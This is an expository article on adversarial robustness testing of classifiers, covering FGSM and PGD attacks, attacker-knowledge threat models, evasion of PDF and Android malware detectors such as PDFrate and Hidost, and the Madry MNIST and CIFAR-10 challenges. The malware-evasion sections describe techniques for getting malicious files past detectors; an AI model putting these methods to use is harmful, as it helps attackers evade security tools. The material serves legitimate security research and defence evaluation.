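# Testing a classifier against an attacker who knows its architecture and training data

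## What the attacker knows and what is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as marking an email as spam or legitimate. Anyone who gains from a wrong answer has a reason to alter inputs to get one, so researchers test a classifier, called the *target*, by attacking it themselves. The result depends heavily on what they allow the attacker to know. An attacker with a copy of the target can search for its mistakes directly. An attacker who has no copy, but knows how the target was built and which examples it was trained on, has to build a stand-in, called a *surrogate*, find inputs that fool the surrogate, and send those to the target in the hope that they fool it too.

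A trained classifier consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is the form of the computation, for instance the number and kind of layers in a neural network. The weights are the numbers that the computation uses, anywhere from a handful to billions. Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that is close to zero when the classifier puts high confidence in an input's true class and large when it puts high confidence in a wrong one. It starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps so that the average loss over the training examples falls. Each step uses the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The gradient can also be calculated for the input, with the weights held fixed. It then has one number per pixel, which gives the direction and strength of that pixel's effect on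 the loss. Attackers change the input to increase the loss.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the first ones to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. Adversarial examples drew wider attention after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that changes too small to see could fool deep networks for image recognition.

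### The attack problem

Write x for an input, y for its true class, θ for the weights and L for the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. For images, researchers most often measure size as the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Real attackers don't keep to such a limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that this limit matches real threats poorly but defend it because it gives a precise quantity to measure. They note that for malware, the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the altered program still does its harm.

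The simplest way to attack the problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the gradient once and moves every feature by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

A classifier with two features is enough to illustrate the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂, and it labels an input "malicious" if the score is positive and "harmless" if it is negative. A malicious input at (0.6, 0.7) has the score 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly. The logistic regression loss for a malicious input is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.47 here. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is about (−0.76, +0.38), so the loss rises if x₁ falls or x₂ grows. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so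 with a budget of 0.2 per feature it moves the input to (0.4, 0.9). The score is now 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, the loss is 0.74, and the classifier labels the malicious input "harmless".

The score fell by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.2 × (2 + 1). No other change within the budget can lower the score further, because both features have already moved as far as allowed in the more damaging direction. FGSM therefore solves the attack problem exactly for any linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the damage also grows with the number of features. With n features and weights of average size m, the score can shift by εmn, so thousands of tiny changes to an image add up to a large change in the score. The error rate of their logistic regression, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of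 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

A neural network is not linear, and the gradient at x describes its loss well only close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and if a step moves a feature outside the allowed region, Π returns it to the edge. On the two-feature example, four steps of 0.05 lead to the same point as FGSM, (0.4, 0.9), and Π undoes every step after that. On networks, the two attacks can give very different results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points in the allowed region, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers.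 They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would rarely find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss could still exist.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked inputs so that it resists them. At each step the trainer attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. The procedure seeks the weights with the smallest maximum loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had done this with FGSM and cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues showed how misleading such a figure can be. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their larger network trained on FGSM inputs scored 95.1% against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD at a budget of 8/255. The same architecture trained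 on PGD inputs scored 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against PGD, but training on PGD inputs lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still lists lower accuracy and the extra computation for attacks during training as the method's main drawbacks.

Defenses have improved steadily since then, but the problem isn't solved. *Auto-ART* (2026) used ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, with scores at the same budget from 43.21% to 70.69%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the model at 70.69% in fifth place.

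### What an attacker may know

FGSM and PGD both use the target's gradient, which can't be computed without the weights. An attacker without the weights may still know much about the target. Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. Describing the tests in the literature requires a somewhat finer list.

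The features are the quantities that the classifier takes as input. For an image they are the pixels, which everyone knows, but for a malware detector they may be the permissions an app requests or the functions it calls, and an attacker may have to guess. An attacker may also know the architecture, the training data, and the training method, which includes the loss, the number of steps and any adversarial training. The random seed is the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. An attacker who had the seed and everything listed before it could in principle repeat the training run on the same hardware and software and get the target's weights. The weights fully determine the classifier's behaviour. Apart from the training recipe, an attacker may know whether a defence is in place and what the target outputs for inputs the attacker submits.

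Every attacker knows something about the classifier. Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge" because anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

Five kinds of attacker recur in the tests. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its weights. A near-white-box attacker knows the architecture, training data and training method but not the trained weights. This attacker can train surrogates the same way the target was trained, but doesn't know the outcome of the random draws in the target's training. A transfer attacker prepares inputs on surrogates and sends them to the target without first testing them on it. The near-white-box attacker is the best-informed kind of transfer attacker. A query attacker can submit inputs to the target and use its answers to improve the attack. An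 unaware attacker does not know that a defence is in place. For example, this attacker may have a classifier's full weights but not know that its owner has put a filter in front of it.

| Attacker | Architecture, training data and method | Weights | Presence of a defence | Target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | yes, from a private copy |
| Near-white-box | yes | no | yes | no |
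| Other transfer attackers | in part | no | varies | no |
| Query | varies | no | varies | yes |
| Unaware | varies | sometimes | no | varies |

Published labels do not follow these distinctions. Mądry and colleagues attacked their network using an independently trained copy of it, which is a near-white-box test, but called the attack "black-box". Under NIST's definitions, an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights is "gray-box", and a "black-box" attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries. Biggio and Roli's usual "limited-knowledge" attacker is weaker than the near-white-box one because it must collect similar data instead of using the real training set. *CARD* (2026), which proposes a way to train small robust classifiers, reports FGSM, PGD and other attacks computed on the target itself, but still uses "black-box" for a test with inputs prepared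 on independently trained surrogates.

Attackers cannot always be ranked by what they know. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, sort an attacker's possible knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training and the defence. They say that one piece of information dominates another if the attacker can compute the second from the first. Weights dominate scores, since an attacker with the weights can run the classifier to get its confidence in each class. Scores dominate bare labels, since the label is the class with the highest score. But an attacker with only the training data and one with only query access each know something the other cannot work out, so this definition does not rank them. *SoK* (2023), an earlier survey of pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks, separates such attackers by how detailed the target's feedback is, whether they can query it interactively,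 and how much useful data they hold.

In their survey of published attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum confirmed that information about the model has an outsized effect on an attack's success. They also found that transfer attackers who lack this information can be nearly as strong if they have information about the training data or the training process. If that holds generally, keeping the weights secret protects a classifier less than one would expect.

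### Worst-case accuracy

For a fixed test set and budget, the worst-case accuracy given what the attacker knows is the classifier's lowest accuracy under any attack that uses only that knowledge.

"Using only" means that the attacker must fix a procedure in advance, and the accuracy is an average over all the targets consistent with what the attacker knows. Without this rule, someone who knows nothing about the target could find the changes that fool it by a lucky guess, and knowledge would be irrelevant to the definition. A white-box attacker's knowledge leaves only one possible target, while for a near-white-box attacker the possible targets are the networks that the same recipe would produce from different random draws.

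More knowledge can never raise the lowest accuracy an attacker can cause. An attacker who knows everything another knows, and more, can always ignore the extra information and run the other's best attack.

The two-feature example illustrates the ordering with numbers. Suppose the target is one of four equally likely linear classifiers, with weights (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), each with a constant added so that the input scores 0.5 in favour of its true class. At a budget of 0.2, no single change to the input fools more than one of the four. An attacker who knows only the list succeeds one time in four, for a worst-case accuracy of 75%. Knowing the sign of the first weight leaves two candidates and lowers the accuracy to 50%. Knowing both signs lowers it to 0%. Extra knowledge never weakens the attacker, but it doesn't always help. Here, an attacker who knew both signs would choose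 the same change with or without knowing the sizes 2 and 1.

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) built a theory on a closely related definition in *Adversarial Example Games*. Their attacker knows only a set of models that contains the target. Each further fact about the target's architecture, data or training shrinks the set, and a white-box attacker's set contains only the target. They judge an attack by its effect on the most resistant model in the set, whereas the definition above takes an average. The ordering still holds, because removing models from a set cannot make its most resistant member more resistant. For linear classifiers, they found the best attack exactly. Without access to the target, the attacker finds the linear classifier with the lowest loss under attack, which is the one that adversarial training of a logistic regression would produce, and shifts every feature by ε against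 the sign of its weights. This pushes the averages of the two classes towards each other, which hurts every linear classifier that depends on the distance between them.

Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against attacks that used the same method and budget and differed only in the attacker's knowledge. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered photographs. Seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself, a white-box attack, reduced this to 50.0%. Computing the steps on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. Computing them on a copy given ordinary training, which an attacker unaware of the adversarial training would use, reduced it to 86.0%.

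These figures are robust accuracies, meaning the share of all test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, and they differ on whether to count inputs that the classifier already got wrong. Both measures depend on the attack used. A better attack with the same knowledge might cause more errors, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. If the attacker's knowledge is consistent with several possible targets, the bound applies to the average over them, and a test on one network is a sample of that average. When Mądry and colleagues raised the number of white-box steps from 7 to 20, accuracy dropped from 50.0% to 45.8%, although the attacker had learned nothing new. The 64.2% for the independent copy came from a single surrogate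 and is also an upper bound, so the gap between the two worst-case accuracies could be smaller or larger than the 18 points measured.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the same point in terms of loss. They define adversarial risk as the average, over inputs, of the highest loss anywhere within distance ε of the input:

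adversarial risk = E[ max L(θ, x′, y) over x′ within ε of x ].

This is the white-box case, with the attack problem solved perfectly for every input. No one can compute it exactly for a large network, so testers run some attack and record the loss it achieves, which is never higher than the true maximum. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the classifier's obscurity to that attack. This difference can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two defences. PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them, had scored 75% on CIFAR-10 in its original kind of test, compared with 47% for an adversarially trained network. Under stronger attacks PixelDefend fell below 10%, while for the adversarially trained network Uesato and colleagues could establish only that the true figure is below 47%.

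Comparing white-box and transfer attacks provides a partial check on the white-box result. If a transfer attack does more damage than a white-box one, the white-box attack cannot have been the best available. The likely cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that fool the classifier. Carlini and colleagues recommend running transfer attacks for this reason. Passing the check proves little, however, since both attacks may be weak.

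Today's standard tests do not close the gap either. RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and counts the classifier as failing on an input if any of them succeeds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong defence or only a weak attack. They assembled combinations of attacks from a larger pool, and under the ℓ∞ limit these did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences held back for testing. Even their benchmark for the worst case is only the best result that any attack in the pool achieved.

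### Why security tests assume an informed attacker

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, should need to be secret. Security engineers apply this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, well beyond ciphers. A design has many users, lasts for years and is hard to replace, so a single leak can do great harm to anyone who relies on keeping it secret.

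Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers. They say a test should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even when the attacker cannot see the weights. They allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at every use qualifies, provided the attacker knows its distribution. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents a defence that uses randomness in this way. It reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, against a white-box attack that averages over 20 random draws. Averaging gives the attacker a usable gradient even though the attacker cannot predict any single draw.

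Trained weights make a poor key by these standards. Replacing them requires a new training run, which is expensive for a large network, and every answer the target gives reveals something about them. A more direct worry, which the near-white-box test examines, is that an attacker may not need the target's weights at all. If inputs prepared on a freshly trained copy fool the target nearly as often as inputs prepared on the target itself, changing the weights after a leak would achieve little.

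Full knowledge is still a strong assumption, and its advocates do not claim that most attackers have it. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, calls this case unlikely in practice but tests it because it bounds the damage and gives a reference point for weaker attackers. How much knowledge a tester should assume the attacker has depends on the purpose of the test.

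One purpose of testing is to predict how a classifier will perform against a particular attacker. The operator of a spam filter that runs on private servers may want to know what spammers can do with the knowledge and access they have, and a transfer or query attack is then the right test. The result holds only as long as the assumptions about that knowledge and access remain true. A leaked file, a published dataset or a former employee who shares details can suddenly give spammers more information than the test assumed.

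The other purpose is to measure the worst case, which is useful even if no real attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, since resisting one is the bare minimum for any defence. For this purpose the attacker should have every advantage, including knowledge of the defence and time to design an adaptive attack, meaning one made for that defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) restates this rule for defences of language models and adds that testers should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power.

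A classifier that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every less-informed attacker within that budget. Withstanding a near-white-box attacker, who lacks the weights, doesn't show that the classifier would hold up if the attacker obtained them.

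## A malware detector attacked with four levels of knowledge

A malware detector is a classifier that labels files as malicious or harmless. Attackers can change a file as much as they like, as long as it still works. Much of the early testing used PDF files, a popular carrier for malware because they can contain scripts and whole programs.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) tested PDF detectors against two attackers. The attacker with "perfect knowledge" has white-box access to the trained classifier. The attacker with "limited knowledge" knows the features and the type of classifier but not the weights or training data, and trains a surrogate classifier on other files from the same source.

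The targets were small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Each target was trained on 500 files, with the counts of about 100 structural keywords as features. Adding a keyword to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only raise the counts, by at most 50 in total. An attacker with full knowledge got almost every malicious file past a linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker using a surrogate trained on only 100 files succeeded slightly less often.

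The surrogate's training labels came from the target, so this attacker had some access to the target's outputs. This made little difference, because the target labelled almost every file correctly and the true labels gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that Biggio and colleagues altered only the keyword counts and did not build the corresponding PDF files. The white-box results also depended on the attack method. The basic attack fooled the neural networks much less often than the SVMs, but only because the networks' scores barely changed across large regions, which left little gradient to follow. Once the attack also steered towards the features of known harmless files, it fooled the networks far more often.

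### PDFrate and the four scenarios

Two members of that team, Šrndić and Laskov, then attacked PDFrate, a public online service that scored any submitted PDF from 0 to 100% for how malicious it looked (*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, 2014). PDFrate uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random part of the training data. Each tree classifies a file through a series of questions about its features, such as whether it contains more than ten fonts. The score is the share of the 1,000 trees that vote "malicious".

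Its developers, Smutz and Stavrou, had described 135 of its 202 features in a technical report. They had also published a list of the 10,000 training files, which came from a public collection called Contagio. An outsider could therefore rebuild much of the system.

Šrndić and Laskov describe an attacker's knowledge with three letters. F stands for good knowledge of the features, T of the training data, and C of the classifier's type and settings. They tested only the four of the eight possible combinations that include F, because they knew of no technique for attacking without it. Good knowledge need not be complete. Here F meant knowing the 135 published features. The attacker could change 68 of these, 35 in either direction and 33 only upwards.

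| Scenario | Surrogate | Surrogate's training data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | SVM | substitute | imitation, gradient |
| FC | random forest | substitute | imitation |
| FT | SVM | original | imitation, gradient |
| FTC | random forest | original | imitation |

The substitute data matched the original data in size and in the ratio of malicious to harmless files. Its malicious files came from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files, and its harmless files came from web searches.

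C does not include the trained forest itself, so none of the four scenarios was a white-box test. The FTC attacker lacked the weights (in a forest, the tests in each tree) and was close to a near-white-box attacker, though with a third of the features missing.

In the imitation attack, which Šrndić and Laskov call mimicry, the attacker picks a harmless file and changes the malicious file's features to match it as closely as possible. The attacker repeats this with 30 harmless files, scores the results on the surrogate, and submits the one with the lowest score. The gradient attack, which comes from the 2013 study, uses the surrogate to guide every change, not just to choose among finished candidates. It follows the surrogate's gradient towards lower scores. A second term, based on an estimate of how densely harmless files occupy each region, pulls the features towards those of real harmless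 files. Without that term, the attack can end up far from any training file, where the surrogate's score is unreliable.

Šrndić and Laskov built real files, which the 2013 study did not do. They inserted text that PDF readers skip but PDFrate counted. They could only approximate an attack's target features, because changing one feature often changes others. In one case the gradient attack's target file size was −426,760 bytes, and the finished file was 26,782 bytes.

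### What each kind of knowledge added

All the attacks started from the same 100 malicious files, chosen at random from PDFrate's training set. Šrndić and Laskov expected these to be especially hard to disguise because PDFrate had already learned from them. Before the attacks, PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100%. All four attackers were transfer attackers, since they prepared everything offline and submitted only the final files.

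Every attack lowered the scores sharply. The median score after imitation was 42% in scenario F, 37% in FC and 28% in FTC. After the gradient attack it was 34% in F and 29% in FT. With a cut-off of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed as harmless under every attack except imitation in F. The best attack with full knowledge of F, T and C produced a median only about 6 points lower than the best features-only attack. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowledge of the features was the main source of PDFrate's insecurity, and that knowing the training data and the type of classifier was helpful to the attacker but not crucial.

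The training data also helped the attacker predict whether a file would get through, which matters to someone who gets only one attempt. The attacker can use the surrogate's score as a forecast of PDFrate's. Šrndić and Laskov compared the scores from the two random forests with PDFrate's scores for the same imitation files. The forest trained on substitute data gave its files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. The forest trained on the original data gave its files 29%, and PDFrate gave them 28%. That is very close for a copy that lacked 67 features and was trained with different random draws, although matching medians do not prove that the two agreed on each file.

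The way the attacker chose files may explain part of the error with substitute data, because picking the lowest of 30 scores favours files that the surrogate happens to score too low. But selection alone cannot explain the error, since the FTC attacker picked files in the same way and still got an accurate forecast.

The SVMs gave worse forecasts. The one trained on substitute data was 99.5% accurate on files of that kind but only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training data, and it labelled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files harmless before any attack. An SVM trained on the original data was 98.5% accurate on the substitute data, so moving from substitute to original data lowered accuracy much more than the reverse. After the gradient attack, both SVMs placed all the files well inside the harmless region, so an attacker who trusted them would have expected every file to succeed.

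A stronger attack on a surrogate doesn't necessarily work better on the target. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports that stronger white-box attacks transfer less well in malware detection.

### Whether extra knowledge matters so little

The 6-point gap is a poor measure of how much the extra knowledge helped, because the two attackers used different methods. The gradient attack requires a score that changes smoothly with the features. A random forest's score stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees, then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Šrndić and Laskov therefore could not run the gradient attack on their forests, and the best-informed attacker had to use the cruder method.

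The choice of method mattered more than the gap. In scenario F, switching from imitation to the gradient attack lowered the median by 8 points with no change in knowledge. Knowledge also looks more valuable when each method is compared with itself across scenarios. Imitation improved by 14 points between F and FTC, 5 from knowing the classifier and 9 from then adding the training data. The gradient attack improved by 5 points when the attacker gained the training data. The original data helped imitation by supplying harmless files that PDFrate had learned to classify as harmless and by making the surrogate better at choosing among the candidates.

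Extra knowledge can never make an attacker's best option worse, so the FTC attacker could have done at least as well as the 28% suggests. For example, this attacker could have run the gradient attack on an SVM and used the accurate local forest to choose which files to submit. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, recommends a similar approach, in which the attacker optimises on a surrogate with a smoother score and then tests the results against the target. An attacker whose only tool needs gradients gains little from knowing that the target is a random forest, because that tool can't attack a forest directly.

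The claim about features also goes beyond what the experiment tested. Every attacker knew the features, so the results show that this knowledge was enough to do great damage, but not how much worse an attacker would have done without it or what the trained forest would have added. The experiment used one detector and 100 files, so differences of 5 or 6 points could easily change with another sample.

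### Retraining on the expected attack

When Smutz and Stavrou designed PDFrate, they expected attackers to replace the most informative features of a malicious file with random values typical of harmless files. As a defence, they proposed altering some of the malicious training files in the same way and retraining the detector, which is adversarial training against one specific attack.

Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt this defence and confirmed that it worked against the attack Smutz and Stavrou had anticipated. However, the retrained classifier's accuracy fell below 10% against the imitation attack from scenario FTC. Retraining on imitation files restored its resistance to that attack.

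The anticipated attack was also a weak threat in practice. It did serious damage when Šrndić and Laskov changed only the feature values, but almost none when they built real files. They could change only five of the ten most important features, and each change also altered other features.

Recent tests of adversarial training for malware detectors run into the same problem. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trained detectors against PGD, which makes small changes throughout the input, and against MalGuise, which makes a few changes to a program while preserving its structure. Training against MalGuise did not protect against PGD, and training against PGD did not consistently protect against MalGuise. One explanation, from *Phantomware* (2026), is that a detector trained this way learns the patterns left by the particular attacks used in training.

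McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, found a similar limit for Android apps. Training on their own attack cut the success of two white-box attacks to below 17%, including one they had not trained on. But the protection shrank as the attacker gained app modifications that the defender had not trained against. A defender who relies on retraining therefore needs to know a good deal about the attacker.

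### An attacker who can see the scores

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, used the target's scores instead of a surrogate. Their query attacker knows the features only roughly but sees the score of every file submitted. The attack starts with a malicious PDF and creates 48 variants by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing parts. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does, and discards those that have lost their malicious behaviour. It then builds the next round from the variants with the lowest scores, for up to 20 rounds.

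For all 500 malicious files in the test, the search found a variant that was still harmful but that PDFrate labelled harmless. This took less than six days on one desktop computer, or about 16 minutes per file. For 155 of the files, inserting a single page object was enough. In one example, adding pages lowered the score from 99.8% to 43%, mostly because the number of fonts rose from 0 to 70. Malware authors seldom include text, so PDFrate had learned to treat the absence of fonts as a sign of malware.

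The same search also defeated Hidost, an SVM designed to resist evasion. Hidost's developers had tested it on 5,000 malicious files with what they called the strongest conceivable imitation attack, which raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30. Xu and colleagues evaded it with all 500 of their files in about two days. They had selected those files from 10,980 samples. The selection was small mainly because few samples showed network activity in the sandbox and both detectors had to catch the original file.

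To avoid burdening the online service, Xu and colleagues attacked the local copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had built from the 135 known features and the original training data. An FTC attacker has the same kind of copy and could run the whole search on it without querying PDFrate. The search needs no gradients, so it works on a random forest. Xu and colleagues did not submit their files to the real PDFrate, and some might not have evaded it, since the search could stop as soon as the copy's score fell below 50%. Even so, this search is a far better use of FTC knowledge than choosing among 30 imitations.

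For 388 of the 500 original files, variants made to fool Hidost also fooled the copy of PDFrate. Variants made to fool the copy of PDFrate also fooled Hidost for only 2. Hidost's features describe how the parts of a PDF fit together, and changing that structure also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate uses. The changes that fool PDFrate mostly don't affect Hidost's features. An attacker with Hidost could therefore have fooled the copy of PDFrate most of the time without knowing its features or training data, which weakens the case that F is indispensable.

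### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

Hiding the scores, which Xu and colleagues thought might make their search infeasible, is not enough to stop the attack that McFadden and colleagues describe. Their attacker sees only the target's label, "malicious" or "harmless". By practising on a surrogate trained on different data from the target's, the attacker learns a procedure for choosing changes and deciding when to submit the file, then uses it on the target. The procedure succeeded with 78.8% of files on average against seven Android detectors. Across 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, transferring the procedure gave a success rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than transferring finished files that had fooled the surrogate. The procedure also lets the attacker try again after a failure, so better transfer may not account for the whole gain.

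Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, ran both white-box and query attacks on Android detectors. With the weights, the white-box attack got all 100 test apps past two detectors, Drebin and SecSVM, changing an average of 8.6 components per app. With only the scores and ten queries, the query attack succeeded with 94% of apps against Drebin and 96% against SecSVM on the same collection of apps, but it changed an average of 337 components per app across the four detectors it faced. The tests used different limits and different versions of the detectors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a success rate alone can leave out much of what an attacker loses by not having the weights. On a newer collection of apps, the query attack averaged 85% success within ten queries.

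Scano and colleagues also checked whether the altered apps still worked by comparing their behavior before and after the attack. Of 50 apps from their own query attack, 46 behaved as before. Only 28 of 50 did so for an earlier query attack, which reduces that attack's average success rate on the older apps from 84% to about 47%. Many earlier studies had checked only that an app could be installed and started. The PDFrate study used an online analysis service, Wepawet, to confirm that its files were still malicious. Xu and colleagues point out that Wepawet detects malicious content without confirming that it runs in a real PDF reader. The risk that the attack stopped the files from working was probably small in the PDFrate study, since PDF readers skip the inserted text.

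Some tests still give the attacker no information about the target. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) evaluated a new PDF detector with four attacks, including reverse mimicry, which hides malicious content inside a harmless file. Reverse mimicry doesn't change with the target, so it is convenient for comparing detectors that use different features. It also means that resisting the attack is weak evidence of how a detector would fare against an attacker who had studied that detector.

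*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest recent measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing a model's weights. The attacks targeted Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that doesn't check for its kind of malware. Gmail was running weights that Google had published, so anyone could carry out a white-box attack. Changing ten bytes per file fooled Magika about 90% of the time.

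Nasr and colleagues then tested how much Gmail would gain by switching to a retrained version with secret weights. They assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and training code and has similar training data, which is slightly less than a near-white-box attacker knows. Changes prepared on one surrogate fooled the retrained network 35% of the time at ten bytes, a drop of 55 points. But an attacker can also train several surrogates and optimise the changes against all of them at once. The success rate of this ensemble attack approached the white-box level as the number of surrogates grew, so keeping the weights secret mainly increased the amount of computation the attacker needed.

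The defence that Gmail adopted uses a secret key to scramble a file's bytes with one round of AES encryption before the network processes them. Even an attacker who trained 512 surrogates with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Someone with the key and the weights could still defeat the system. The key is short, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends, but replacing it after a leak would require retraining the network, because it was trained on bytes scrambled with that key.

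## Two image classifiers attacked before and after their weights were released

The Gmail test compared two different networks, one with published weights and one retrained in secret. A more direct way to measure how much the weights help an attacker is to let people attack the same network before and after its weights are released. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017 with two public challenges, one using MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the other using the photographs of CIFAR-10. For each challenge, they adversarially trained a network and published its architecture, training data and training code, but kept its weights and random seed secret for several months.

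The accuracies are now out of date. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model from 2023 that keeps 67.31% accuracy against attackers who have its weights, which is more than the 2017 network kept while its weights were secret. The difference between the two rounds is still useful because attackers faced the same network in both.

### How the challenges worked

Besides the code, entrants could download two trained networks for each dataset, one with adversarial training and one with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues later explained that the adversarially trained MNIST network differed from the secret one only in its random starting weights. Entrants were therefore near-white-box attackers who didn't have to train their own surrogate.

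Each entry was an altered version of the full test set of 10,000 images. Entrants could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. They emailed their file to the organisers, who checked that the changes were within the limit and ran the secret network on the images. The score was the network's robust accuracy, so a lower score meant a better attack.

The organisers replied with the overall accuracy and the network's prediction for every image. This gave entrants a little of the information a query attacker gets. Someone could have submitted two altered test sets, seen which images the network misclassified in each, and combined those images in a third. The rules set no limit on the number of entries, but a query attack typically tests thousands of versions of each image, and each entry tested only one. Mądry and colleagues reported about fifteen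 MNIST submissions in all, so entrants can't have learned much this way.

The organisers also published a SHA-256 digest of each secret file, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file does. After the release, anyone could check that the weights were the ones the organisers had committed to at the start.

The MNIST challenge opened in June 2017 and stopped taking entries on 15 October. The organisers released the weights four days later. The CIFAR-10 challenge ran from July to 10 December, when the organisers released its weights. Each dataset then got a second leaderboard for white-box attacks, with the same budget and file format.

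### MNIST

The MNIST target was a small network with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. Croce and Hein (2020) measured 98.53% accuracy on unaltered digits in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They do not specify which of the two adversarially trained copies they tested, but the earlier result they compare with is the secret network's leaderboard score.

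| Attack on the MNIST network | Had the weights | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the public copy with adversarial training | no | June 2017 | 97.79% |
| PGD on the public copy with ordinary training | no | June 2017 | 96.81% |
| FGSM on a different architecture | no | June 2017 | 94.36% |
| PGD on three copies with adversarial training | no | July 2017 | 93.54% |
| AdvGAN | no | September 2017 | 92.76% |
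| FGSM | yes | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | yes | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random starts | yes | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Guided Local Attack | yes | August 2021 | 88.00% |

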